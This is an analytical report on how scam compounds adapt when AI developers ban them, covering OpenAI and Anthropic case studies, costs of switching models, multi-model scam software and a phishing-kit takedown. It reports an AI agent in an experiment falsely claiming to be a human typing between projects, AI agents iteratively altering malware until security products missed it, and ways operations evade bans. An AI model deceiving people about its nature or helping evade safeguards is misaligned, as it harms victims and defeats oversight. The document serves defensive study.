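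Offenders can also learn from public sources why a scam failed. Scambaiters interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) said that scammers watch scambaiting videos and change their behaviour in response. They were describing tech-support scammers, who pretend to fix computers over the phone, and whom they could observe only on calls. Still, a compound could learn in the same way from videos, news stories or an AI developer's threat report.

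The most direct test of the last step, the spread of a lesson, is a simulation. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) put 10 AI agents playing fraudsters on a simulated social network with 100 honest ones. It ran five rounds of bans and, after each round, gave the remaining fraudsters the public posts of their newly banned accomplices. The share of fraudsters that the system detected fell from about 90% to about 75%, and it banned no honest agents. With only 10 fraudsters, one or two evasions could account for a drop of that size. The result does show that offenders who survive a ban can learn from it, even if they never learn the rule behind it. It doesn't show whether workers in a compound study each other's bans this carefully.

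### What the insiders described

Gressel and colleagues' interviews show how a compound could spread a change, but not how often a block prompts one. Of the 145 insiders they interviewed, 115 had low-level jobs. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. A low-level worker knows when the script changes, but not necessarily whether the change is a response to a ban or just a better way to make money.

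The compounds standardise the work by training new workers for weeks and giving them playbooks and prepared dialogue to paste in. Team leaders and managers refine the scripts. In the Myanmar division where 87% of about 300 staff did the conversational work, a new script would have to reach some 260 people. The managers who decide how to respond to the signals rely on workers to report them, and fear may distort those reports. Koorimannil said his employers beat him for underperforming. A worker who might be beaten has good reason to hide a lost account or to blame a filter for a bad week.

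Some managers have started to distribute prompt libraries, which are collections of instructions to an AI model that have worked well. One example is a prompt for translating text into Spanish in a warm, affectionate tone. Gressel and colleagues class prompt libraries as an emerging practice, meaning that fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards (at most 11 people) mentioned them. The managers' stated purpose was to raise success rates. A library would also be an efficient way to share wording that gets past a refusal, but there is no evidence that managers used the libraries to get round safeguards.

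Of those 34 insiders, 30 said they reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. The compounds may have started using VPNs in response to earlier blocks, but managers may equally have introduced them as a precaution before anyone had blocked them.

Full automation, which the insiders said was still too expensive, would also let compounds learn faster. A manager could edit one instruction to the software instead of retraining 260 people, and would no longer depend on frightened workers to pass on the signs needed to diagnose a block. The researchers add that an operation without a large workforce would be less exposed to raids.

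In the researchers' week-long experiment, the AI agent was more persuasive than the human partners. The 22 volunteers sent it 70–80% of their messages and trusted it more overall. The difference on two narrower measures, reliability and trust in online communication, could have been due to chance.

When one volunteer asked whether the agent was using AI to answer, it claimed to be typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, it avoided suspicion by apologising for being forgetful.

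The experiment probably overstates how well the agent would hold a real target's attention, because the researchers asked the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. It can't show whether strangers would keep talking to an agent in the first days, when many real targets drop out. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. A week is also short for a scam that can take months, and installing a harmless app is a much smaller step than sending money. The experiment also provides little evidence about how scammers learn from being blocked, because nobody tried to block the agent.

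### No block, no lesson

Gressel and colleagues report that three commercial filters, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, detected 0% of the romance scams in their test. The filters flagged some of the conversations, as many as 18.8% for OpenAI's, but the researchers judged every flag to be a mistake. One filter flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The OpenAI and Google filters look for abusive language, and they also missed every tax scam and online-shopping scam in the test, so their failure to catch any romance scams doesn't show that romance scams are especially hard to detect. Meta's Llama Guard is a more useful comparison because it caught most of the other scams. Human experts checked only 40% of the artificial conversations. More importantly, the researchers tested filters that screen messages one at a time. They did not test developers' reviews of whole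 accounts, which have repeatedly caught scam compounds.

Still, the test implies that a safeguard that never acts on an operation gives it no reason to change. If a filter lets every romance scam through, the scammers have nothing to adapt to, and their methods stay as they were. A researcher who saw the same scripts in use year after year might wrongly conclude that the scammers can't adapt.

Mistaken flags differ slightly because they do produce a signal. A worker who lost an account over the joke about awkwardness might tell colleagues to stop making jokes. They would be adapting to a defence, but the change would not help them evade fraud detection, since the filter had not detected any fraud.

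The opposite problem arises when a developer replaces a weak safeguard with a good one. In the first weeks, operations still use methods they developed when nothing stopped them, so the block rate may be higher than at any later time. Before drawing conclusions from an operation's stable behaviour, an evaluator should check whether the safeguard has ever caused it to lose an account, a conversation or a payment.

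### OpenAI's scam cases

OpenAI has published cases in which it banned the ChatGPT accounts of scam operations, most of them apparently based in Cambodia. The table shows how little is publicly known about what happened next.

| Published | Operation | Source of the lead | Behaviour after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Romance and investment scam, Cambodia | Not named | Not reported |
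| February 2025 | Task scam, Cambodia | Meta | Not reported |
| June 2025 | "Wrong Number" task scam, probably Cambodia | Not named, but a scam text reached an OpenAI investigator | Not reported |
| October 2025 | Several networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Not named, but one network texted an OpenAI investigator | An invented excuse after WhatsApp's bans; attempts to hide AI use, cause uncertain |
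| February 2026 | "Date Bait" romance and task scam, very probably Cambodia | Not named | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Mixed scams around Poipet, Cambodia | WhatsApp | Not reported |

The accounts described in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) mostly translated chats between Chinese and either Japanese or English. Many attempts failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammers to leave them alone, and some social media comments got no response. An operation learns from signals like these, and a developer whose model translates the replies can see them too. OpenAI could not see whether anyone paid, but some chats mentioned transactions worth thousands of dollars. After banning the accounts, OpenAI shared its findings with other companies. Meta then indicated that the activity seemed to come from a newly established compound, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious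 uses of our models* (2025).

In the other February case, it was Meta that passed information to OpenAI. A task scam offers high pay for trivial online work, then demands money before the victim can withdraw the supposed earnings. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts that translated such conversations between Urdu and English. The targets were often sceptical, and the scammers sometimes wrote to ask why a target had stopped messaging. OpenAI took this as a sign that few people paid. When a target stops replying, the scammers have little way to tell whether the cause was a bank's warning, a relative's advice or boredom.

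The "Wrong Number" operation of June 2025 worked in at least six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. It sent texts to apparently random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The routine opening messages on other apps did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, so a ban would not have affected them. Some victims demanded refunds, which suggests that at least a few had paid. OpenAI says it swiftly disrupted the operation's use of its services, but does not say whether the operators found a substitute.

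### Em-dashes and a false excuse

The October 2025 report comes closest to describing adaptation. OpenAI writes that scam centres very often respond to a disruption by trying to restart with some changes, probably to avoid being caught again. The company is well placed to know this, but it gives no figures for how many centres tried, how long they took or how many succeeded.

In the report's best-known example, scammers who were probably in Cambodia asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many internet users had come to see as a mark of AI writing. In the report's summary, OpenAI takes this as a sign that the scammers knew about the online discussion of em-dashes. The case study, republished as OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), says only that such disguises were "potentially" a response to disruptions or to that discussion.

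The online discussion is the more likely reason the scammers asked for the dashes to be removed. OpenAI receives the request itself, so removing the dashes hides nothing from it and would not help the scammers survive an account ban. It can only help with people who read the finished message, such as a suspicious target or a platform's moderator. The request therefore shows that scammers pay attention to a publicly discussed warning sign, but it is poor evidence that they learned anything from being banned. Nobody knows whether they got more replies without the dashes.

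One operation's response to WhatsApp's bans is a better example, although the change was modest. The operation, based in Cambodia, sent text messages inviting people to WhatsApp groups that imitated a real investment firm. In the groups, scammers posed as an expert and a handful of enthusiastic investors talking to each other. After WhatsApp banned groups linked to the operation, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. They sent one of these messages to an OpenAI investigator.

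The order of events is clear and the change was clearly a response to the ban, which satisfies three of the four conditions for adaptation. It is unknown whether the excuse kept any victims and so restored some of what the operation had lost. The operators wrote one paragraph of text to repair their victims' trust and left the detection problem alone, so they didn't need to understand why WhatsApp had acted. A defender who measured only how quickly the groups reappeared would miss this kind of recovery.

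A Nigerian operation in the same report tried to learn about a defence before encountering it. It directed ChatGPT to a social media platform's public terms of service and asked whether its draft advertisements complied. Platforms can't easily keep these rules secret, because honest advertisers need them, so this kind of check will always be easy.

### Date Bait and Poipet

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that had automated more of its work. "Date Bait" advertised a dating service to Indonesian men. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both handled the conversations, and a supposed mentor pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, whose own software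 called the models directly. A separate case in the same document involves fake law firms that preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud.

In interviews that ended in 2025, insiders described only early trials of automation to Gressel and colleagues. But within months, OpenAI had found an operation that used a chatbot for the first stages of its scams. People still took over for the later stages, as the insiders had predicted.

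Date Bait was also well equipped to notice a block. It had separate departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work, and its managers tracked how each performed. Tracking links recorded where targets came from, and ChatGPT produced daily reports on each victim's status and the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. If a platform had started removing the advertisements, the managers could have seen within a day which department was short of targets. This shows only that they could have detected a block, because OpenAI does not report any block before its own bans, or anything the operation did after them.

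The size of the business is uncertain. OpenAI's main evidence is what the scammers typed, which suggests hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. Workers with quotas may exaggerate in their reports, and OpenAI could not check their claims.

The Poipet operation ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated the police, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Acting on a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. The report reasonably leaves out what those steps were, since describing them would help the group work out how it was blocked. Without a follow-up, outsiders can't tell whether they worked. Total losses are unknown, although the scammers' chats mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands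 of dollars.

OpenAI adds that it routinely sees scammers move between types of scam or combine several, which makes adaptation harder to recognise. The Poipet group, for example, was already collecting fake police fines before OpenAI banned it. If banks began to stop payments to fake investment sites and the group turned to fines, an observer would need to know how much of each scam it ran before the banks acted to tell whether it was responding to them.

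### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found fraudsters at another point in the supply chain. The case studies in its report (Anthropic, 2025) include a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service that creates false identities. The bot ran on Telegram and had more than 10,000 users a month, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, a news article about the report. The bot advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence and helped users write flattering messages to targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea.

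A seller like this learns more from a block than the bot's users do. The users would notice only that the bot had stopped working or had begun to write worse messages. Because the seller deals with the developer's safeguards directly, they see the refusals and bans that all their customers cause, and can fix the problem for everyone at once. Banning the seller interrupts thousands of users, but it also gives the developer's clearest signal to the person with the most reason to study it.

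Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Its fullest example of a learning cycle comes from espionage, not fraud. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. When a product flagged it, the agents altered the software and retested it until the products no longer did. People stepped in mainly to refine the process.

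That group had automated every step from signal to change, and nothing in OpenAI's scam cases resembles this. Fraud may be harder to automate in this way, because a hacker can run a security product privately and get a clear result in minutes, whereas a scammer has to test a new story on people and wait. The hackers' method would transfer more easily to frauds that face an automated check with an immediate result, such as a test of a forged document.

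### What a developer can see

AI developers can learn an unusual amount about the accounts they catch. A social media company sees the finished profile, but an AI developer may also see the drafts, a supervisor's instructions and the dormitory rota. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and manage its accounts, and some of its staff asked about the penalties for online fraud. One user in the Date Bait network gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

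The published cases probably overrepresent careless or talkative operations. A worker who states such an occupation, or texts an investigator by chance, is easier to catch than one who only pastes in sentences to translate. An operation that uses one service for everything is also easier to catch. OpenAI's June 2025 report noted this about fraudulent job applicants, whose use of AI at every step had increased their exposure. The cases may also underrepresent groups that avoid Meta's services, because the two leads that OpenAI names came from Meta and from WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

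The choice of which cases to publish narrows the record further. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A group that quietly translates romantic messages to victims for a year is neither notable nor novel, however much money it steals. A company that publishes such a report also wants to show that it is vigilant, so it has more reason to describe the accounts it banned than the ones it missed.

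OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. This estimate has a related problem, because a scammer's request for a friendlier translation is harder to recognise than someone's question about whether a message is a scam. If OpenAI misses many of the scammers' requests, the true ratio is lower.

The most serious gap in the study of adaptation begins when a developer bans an operation and loses sight of it. The developer will see the operation again only if the same people return and it recognises them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer bans 100 operations. Forty never come back, 30 return and escape notice, and 30 return and get caught again. The developer would know of only 30 attempts to return, all of them failures, when 60 operations had tried and half had succeeded. It also couldn't tell whether the 40 that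 never came back had given up fraud, moved to another company's model or gone back to writing their own messages.

OpenAI has tracked some groups after banning them, but those groups were running political propaganda. In June 2025 it reported that a marketing company in the Philippines seemed to have tried several times to return. In October it described the return of "Stop News", a Russian operation it had exposed a year earlier, which now generated far fewer images. VIGINUM, a French government agency, had also noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. Propaganda is easier to track than romance scams because propagandists post in public, often under the same brand, while a returning scammer writes in private with a new name and a new face.

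Evidence from inside the compounds could fill part of this gap. Koorimannil's smuggled records cover a month of one worker's targets, so at least some compounds keep data that would show replies dropping and recovering. Investigators with such records from the weeks before and after a known ban could measure how long the operation took to recover and see which instructions its managers changed.

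## Switching models, accounts and tools

An operation that loses its ChatGPT accounts can open new ones, pay for another company's model, run a model on its own computers or go back to an ordinary translation service. Economists call this *substitution*. How much a ban hurts the operation therefore depends less on how useful ChatGPT was than on how good the best replacement is.

### What a block costs an operation

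A block costs an operation the difference in profit between what it lost and its next best option, for as long as it has to use that option, plus the cost of switching. For an operation whose work consists of chats with targets, this gives a simple formula:

C = N × D × (c + r) + S

C is the cost of the block, N is the number of chats a day and D is the number of days. The replacement costs c more per chat than the lost model and earns r less per chat because it works less well. S is the one-off switching cost, which covers new subscriptions, technicians' time and any income lost during downtime.

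Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation runs 10,000 chats a day. A replacement model costs $0.002 more per chat and brings in $0.025 less. The operation then pays the new supplier an extra $20 a day and takes $250 a day less from victims, so it is $270 a day worse off, plus the one-off cost of switching.

The next table adds two more options, again with invented numbers.

| What the operation uses instead | Daily loss | Switching cost | Loss over 30 days |
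|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | $270 | $1,500 | $9,600 |
| A downloaded model on its own computers | $350 | $9,000 | $19,500 |
| No AI model | $2,000 | None | $60,000 |

The operation will switch to the other company's model, so the ban costs it $9,600 in the first month. A developer that assumed the operation would have no AI after the ban would estimate the loss at $60,000, more than six times the true figure.

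The operation may also return to the original model through new accounts. Suppose it can already switch freely between the two companies' models, and a new set of accounts for the original costs $540. Using the worse model for two days would also cost it $540, so buying new accounts pays off if they last more than two days. A developer that can't keep a banned operation out can still make returning unprofitable by finding the new accounts quickly.

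The size of the gap also depends on what the operation used the model for. An ordinary translation service can easily replace a model used only for translation. The operation around Poipet that OpenAI banned in 2026 had also used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports and fake trading screens, so it might have needed more than one replacement.

### Software that works with many models

Some of the best evidence on how hard it is to switch tools comes from the software that compounds buy. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined two sets of tools. C4ADS and an Associated Press reporter learned about them from scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. The 007TG suite contained 13 products, mostly for running large numbers of social media accounts. KT Smart Translation, from a company known as KT, translates conversations inside messaging apps.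 Koorimannil, the Indian man who smuggled out records of his targets, had to use KT at the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026).

C4ADS downloaded two of the programs and extracted the code that runs on the user's computer. It also used the companies' websites, help pages and advertisements for freelance programmers.

| Program | What it does | How C4ADS identified the AI | What it found |
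|---|---|---|---|
| SCRM Champion (007TG) | Handles chats on 15 platforms, drafts replies and passes targets between workers | Public list of connections; the code was encrypted | OpenAI's models, and Dify, a service that can switch between models |
| CloudSeven (007TG) | Watches workers' screens and writes reports on their behaviour | Code | More than 20 models and providers |
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats on 14 platforms and offers chatbots | Website, code and questions to the chatbots | Four translation services, including ChatGPT; chatbots based on GPT-4 and Gemini |

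CloudSeven's code could send information to any of its models and convert the reply into a form the program could use. Users could also choose between versions of Anthropic's Claude. Di Girolamo infers that scammers who lost one provider could easily switch to another. That is a reasonable reading of the code, but C4ADS did not observe anyone switching providers.

CloudSeven, the program with all these connections, is the managers' tool, and its AI writes reports about workers. If every provider had cut it off, the managers would have had to monitor their staff in some other way, but the workers could have kept writing to victims. KT is better evidence about the conversations with victims, because a worker who lost ChatGPT there would still have had Google Translate, DeepL and Papago, a South Korean translation service, in the same window. SCRM Champion may have been equally flexible, because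 Dify allows it, but the encrypted code hid which models the program used.

The figure of 20 also overstates the number of independent alternatives. The list mixes models with services that host other companies' models, such as Microsoft's Azure, and it counts Google's Gemini and Gemma separately. Some of the connections may have come with a ready-made component and never been used. Legitimate business software often supports several models too, because customers want to compare prices and keep working when one service fails. 007TG and KT presented their products as help for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and AP notes that the software has legitimate uses. The long list therefore doesn't show that 007TG was responding to bans.

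Code from a user's computer can show which services a program can contact, but not how often anyone used them or whether use shifted after a ban. That information would be on the sellers' servers, which C4ADS could not see. CloudSeven's screen monitoring ran in a separate file, and C4ADS could not tell which models, if any, that file used.

The evidence that KT used GPT-4 is even weaker, because C4ADS asked two of the chatbots which model they ran on. Chatbots can be wrong about this, and a seller can instruct them to give a particular answer. If the answer was right, KT's customers were still using a 2023 model when C4ADS looked in 2025, which suggests that a replacement model may not have to be very good for this kind of work.

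### Keeping the victims after a ban

When WhatsApp bans a scammer's account, the scammer's most valuable loss is usually the ongoing conversations. The 007TG suite included iMX System, a WhatsApp program that offered "permanent data transfers from banned accounts". Other products in the suite kept accounts separate to make bans less likely, or supplied phone numbers for new accounts.

As an invented example, suppose a worker has 30 conversations in progress, each worth an average of $50 to the operation. A ban that wipes out the contacts costs $1,500. If saved records let the worker resume 20 of the conversations from a new account, the cost falls to $500. The worker still has to explain the new number, perhaps with an excuse like the story about a jealous competitor that one Cambodian operation told after WhatsApp banned its groups.

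Saving data from banned accounts is a much more direct response to a defence than supporting many AI models. It still doesn't prove criminal intent, since honest companies that send bulk messages also lose accounts. C4ADS described what 007TG advertised and did not examine iMX System's code, so it is unclear how well the feature worked.

### The buyers, and three banned accounts

AP and FRONTLINE found that scammers who bought the two sets of tools took in tens of millions of dollars. The finding, reported in the Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), relied on an analysis of cryptocurrency payments by the tracing company TRM Labs. Payment records linked 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026).

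These buyers were clearly substantial businesses, but nobody knows how much of the $75 million they owed to 007TG. To estimate that, an investigator would need to know what the same networks would have earned with another tool. If a rival's software would have brought in $70 million, 007TG was worth only the remaining $5 million to them, less any difference in price. (The $70 million is invented.)

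AP found that ChatGPT played the largest part in the software, followed by Gemini. OpenAI and Google both told AP they had robust programmes against such abuse. OpenAI used AP's information to identify and ban three accounts that had been supporting online scams.

The effect of banning three accounts depends on whose they were. If a tool's maker sends all its customers' requests through one account, a single ban can interrupt every compound that rents the tool. If the three accounts belonged to individual workers, the bans would hardly have affected the compounds. AP doesn't establish who held the accounts or report what the users did next. OpenAI had evidently left the accounts open until AP came forward, so its own monitoring had missed the activity or the company had not yet acted on it.

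### The end of 007TG

007TG closed abruptly in December 2025. It said that hackers had broken into its servers and that it could not restore its service. Its websites and Telegram channels disappeared. That month HiSeven, a Singapore company that C4ADS thinks was probably the same business, began winding down its own sites.

Di Girolamo does not identify a definite cause. Transactions in the public Telegram groups of the marketplace Tudou Guarantee effectively stopped at about the same time, so police pressure on the whole trade is one possible cause. But C4ADS could not confirm a direct link between Tudou and 007TG, despite the similar names.

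Some evidence supports the hacking story. After the closure, C4ADS found pages on another software seller's site that advertised 007TG and SCRM Champion but sent visitors to a different tool, Haiwang SCRM. Chinese authorities had seized Haiwang's website in late 2025 and published text logs on it. According to Di Girolamo, the logs confirm that Haiwang's operators had access to SCRM Champion's administration page. They had probably also tried to knock the platform offline by flooding it with traffic.

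If a competitor brought 007TG down, whatever its customers did next was not adaptation to a defence. The closure would still be a useful test of how hard it is to replace a tool, but the redirected pages are poor evidence of that. They may have been a competitor's attempt to capture 007TG's customers, and anyone who followed the link after the seizure would have found a notice about a criminal investigation instead of software.

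Other sellers were interested in those customers. C4ADS's source for the hacking announcement is a 12 December post on another software company's blog, titled with a question about how people working in overseas markets can choose a safer alternative.

By August 2026 similar products were easy to find. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes several that Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference that month. One, called Editone, combines a victim's profile with an invented persona to suggest replies, and includes voice cloning. Another tracks each victim's progress through the scam and sets workers daily targets. Together these programs do much of what 007TG's did, but Witts does not say when they went on sale or whether any of 007TG's customers bought them.

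TRM Labs' method could answer that question. Investigators can follow the wallets that networks used to pay 007TG, so they may be able to find which supplier those networks paid next. The time between the last payment to 007TG and the first payment to its replacement would roughly measure how long the switch took.

Some operations can also build a replacement themselves. *The Anatomy of a Crypto Fraud Pipeline*, by the security company Rapid7, describes a web directory that a cryptocurrency fraud operation had left exposed. It held lists of phone numbers, phishing panels, scripts for voice calls, and evidence that the operator had relied on AI coding assistants throughout. Connecting existing software to a different model is a fairly small programming job, so coding assistants probably make switching easier for groups without skilled programmers. Using these assistants also gives another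 AI developer a chance to notice the operation.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but users can train those refusals away. The developer can't withdraw copies that people already have, and it can't ban people who run the model privately or see their conversations.

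CloudSeven's list included several families of open-weight models, among them Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. C4ADS does not report where these models ran, which matters a great deal to defenders. If an operation rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host can close its account. The operation can then use the same model on another host, losing no quality and paying only for the switch. If it runs the model on its own machines, there is no account to close, but it needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it.

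Open-weight models may be particularly useful to compounds that avoid Chinese AI services for fear of China's police, because a compound can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending anything to China. This is an inference from how such models work, and C4ADS did not report any compound doing this.

There is little evidence from 2026 on how much fraudsters use open-weight models. C4ADS found that one tool supported them, but did not show that scammers used them. The threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic can't show how common this use is, because an operation that ran everything on a private copy of an open-weight model would appear in neither company's cases.

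The insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily probably found it convenient, and its safeguards may rarely have got in their way. So we can't tell from their habits what they would do if ChatGPT became much harder to misuse. If GPT-4 was good enough for KT's customers, an open-weight model only has to write and translate as well as that 2023 system to replace it.

### Weaker safeguards elsewhere

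By the formula, even if a fraud operation can move to a less careful company in an afternoon, one developer's spending on safeguards is pointless only when the replacement is equally good and equally cheap and switching costs almost nothing.

Switching between translation services must be very easy for a worker with KT's software. It is less certain how a switch affects quality and price. An operation that chose ChatGPT over another model presumably saw some advantage in it, which it loses when OpenAI bans it. But it may have chosen ChatGPT only out of habit. An operation that has never tried a cheaper model could discover after a ban that one works just as well, and would then save money.

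OpenAI's reports provide less evidence than they seem to that groups can easily replace one model with another. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly disrupting groups that seemed to use several AI models. One of its examples was a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had ChatGPT write instructions apparently meant for video models. The models did different jobs, so a video model could not have taken over ChatGPT's work when OpenAI banned the accounts. A case would show substitution only if one model took over work that another had done.

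The invented figures in the table of options show how the effect of one company's safeguards depends on another's. If only the first company blocks the operation, the operation loses $9,600 over 30 days. If both companies block it on the same day, it has to use a downloaded model and loses $19,500. The second company's safeguards therefore add $9,900, slightly more than the first company achieved alone. A third or fourth company would add nothing, because no company can take away the downloaded model. Open-weight models limit what all the companies can achieve together, but in this example they can still make the operation lose $19,500.

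Pushing an operation elsewhere can also deprive defenders of evidence. A developer with good monitoring may be able to pass useful evidence to banks, platforms and the police, but only until it bans the operation. If the operation then moves to a company that doesn't look for fraud, it may go unnoticed until victims complain.

Di Girolamo warns that gaps in one country's rules can undo strict rules in another. AP reports that Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules requiring companies to do more to prevent scams or face financial penalties. US officials have mostly asked technology companies to cooperate voluntarily. A minimum legal standard for every company in a large market would help by leaving fraud operations with worse alternatives, but it would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

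### Identity checks and shared signals

Sellers such as 007TG and KT reach AI models through an *API*, a connection that lets one program use another. Di Girolamo recommends that AI developers verify customers' identities before giving them API access, which would raise the cost of coming back after a ban. In the earlier example, new accounts cost $540 and had to last two days to be worth buying. If identity checks raised the price to $2,700, the accounts would have to last ten days.

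This kind of check would probably have caused KT more trouble than 007TG. KT claimed to belong to a Singapore company that C4ADS could not find in Singapore's register, so it would have needed a false or borrowed identity. But HiSeven was a registered company with a named chief executive and a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. HiSeven could very likely have passed any check limited to the customer's identity. To catch a company like that, a developer would also have to ask what its software did and who was buying it.

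Checks also have to cover intermediaries. A seller whom OpenAI turned away might get the same models through a hosting company or a reseller, so OpenAI would need those companies to apply the same rules. Every check takes up honest customers' time and some of their privacy, so it seems sensible to ask more of an API customer who serves thousands of unknown users than of a student with a small project.

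Sharing signals is more promising against operations that switch between services, because it can cut off several of them at once. In May 2026 the US government's Scam Center Strike Force ran a four-day exercise with technology companies. According to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results*, federal investigators gave the companies specific targets in Southeast Asia, and the companies combined these with their own information and worked with each other. The participants included Google and Microsoft, which sell access to AI models, as well as Meta, SpaceX and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the published list, though it may be incomplete.

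The exercise disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, the Associated Press reports. Accounts are cheap, so the total doesn't show how many operations lost something they could not quickly replace. Companies also acted against the same targets in the same week, which may have been more valuable, because an operation that loses its email, social media profiles and internet connection together can't use one to rebuild the others.

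Sharing information about fraud that uses AI models is difficult because each company sees a different part of the operation. When a scam compound rents an AI tool, the model's developer may see only the tool's maker, while WhatsApp sees the workers' accounts and a cryptocurrency exchange sees the payments. Each company needs to share details that another can recognise, such as a phone number or wallet address. Each also needs to check the evidence before it acts and give the customer a way to appeal. Otherwise, if one company wrongly labels a translation business as a scam tool and the others copy the label, an honest customer loses every supplier at once.

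Sharing records would also help developers find out whether their bans work. If two developers compared records a month after a round of bans, they could at least count the operations that had moved from one to the other.

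## How quickly fraud-as-a-service markets recover

Seizing a criminal supplier's servers affects all its customers on the same day, whereas banning one operation's accounts affects only one customer of the criminal market. The effect of a seizure can still be hard to measure. After police and technology companies took down the phishing service Tycoon 2FA in March 2026, one security company reported that the service had fully recovered, another that its customers had moved to rivals, and a third that it was still down by more than 90% in June. The companies were counting different things over different periods.

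### Four measures of recovery

*Time to first reappearance* runs from the disruption to the first new activity. The *depth of the fall* is the share of expected activity that is missing at the lowest point. Recovery time, as before, ends only when activity is back at its expected level. *Total activity averted* is expected activity minus observed activity, added up over the whole period:

A = Σ (Eₜ − Oₜ)

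A is the total activity averted, Eₜ is the activity expected in week t without intervention, and Oₜ is the activity observed that week. If the service does more business than expected in a week, Eₜ − Oₜ is negative and lowers the total.

Suppose a service's customers run 100 campaigns a week before a takedown, then 20, 50, 80 and 100 in the four weeks after it (these numbers are invented). The takedown's effect depends on how the business would have developed without it.

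| Expected without the takedown | Depth of the fall | Recovery | Campaigns averted in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 100 a week | 80% | Fourth week | 150 |
| Growing by 10 each week | 82% | Not yet | 250 |
| Shrinking by 10 each week | 78% | Third week | 50 |

The observed campaigns are the same in every row, but the number of campaigns averted varies fivefold. The depth of the fall hardly changes, because the worst week came before the business had time to grow or shrink much.

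Interpreting the time to first reappearance also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the takedown. If a small service's customers normally launch one campaign every ten days, a week of silence after a takedown means very little. Activity the day after a takedown is also ambiguous, because it may come from servers that the police never touched, in which case the service survived and did not have to be rebuilt.

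### What the police took from Tycoon 2FA

Many online accounts require a second proof of identity as well as a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Tycoon 2FA, a kit that appeared in 2023, let people with little technical skill get past this check. According to Cloudflare (2026), sellers rented it on Telegram from about $120. The kit sat between the victim and the real Microsoft or Google sign-in page, passed on the password and code, and kept the session cookie, a small file the real site uses to recognise someone who has already signed in. With the cookie, someone renting the kit could read the victim's email and send false invoices from the victim's address.

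On 4 March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and police from six countries seized 330 web domains that formed the core of the service. Cloudflare, whose network the operators had used to hide their pages from security scanners, removed thousands more. It had traced about 24,000 related domains, some registered with companies in countries that don't cooperate, and it put warning pages in front of those that nobody could seize. Intel 471's *Born to Bypass MFA* reports that investigators had identified the alleged ringleader, but the announcements mentioned no arrests.

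The operation removed only one part of what a customer needed. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes a market where separate services supplied page templates, hosting, bulk email and ways to make money from stolen access. A customer who lost Tycoon still had a list of targets, a way to send messages and somewhere to send the money.

### Four counts of the same takedown

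| Company | What it counted | What happened | Data end in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Break-ins through Tycoon that it had to clean up | Down to 25% of the earlier level for two days, then a full return | March |
| Okta | Tycoon attempts on Microsoft accounts that sign in through Okta | 885 in the month before, 1,470 through the end of March, 631 in April | April |
| Barracuda | Monthly attacks using Tycoon and three rival kits | Tycoon from about 9 million to 2 million; all four from about 20 million to 23 million | About April |
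| Microsoft | Emails leading to Tycoon pages | Down 15% in March, 22% in April, 74% in May and 20% in June | June |

CrowdStrike's count comes closest to measuring successful crime. According to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*, the service began to recover on the day of the announcement. However, most of the phishing domains it lists as evidence have known registration dates, all before the takedown and some by many months, so these domains had evidently survived. The company also infers that the operators acquired eight network addresses after the takedown, but five of the addresses in its list first appeared on 1 or 2 March. It does say that the operators kept registering new domains and making decoy pages with generative AI at their usual pace.

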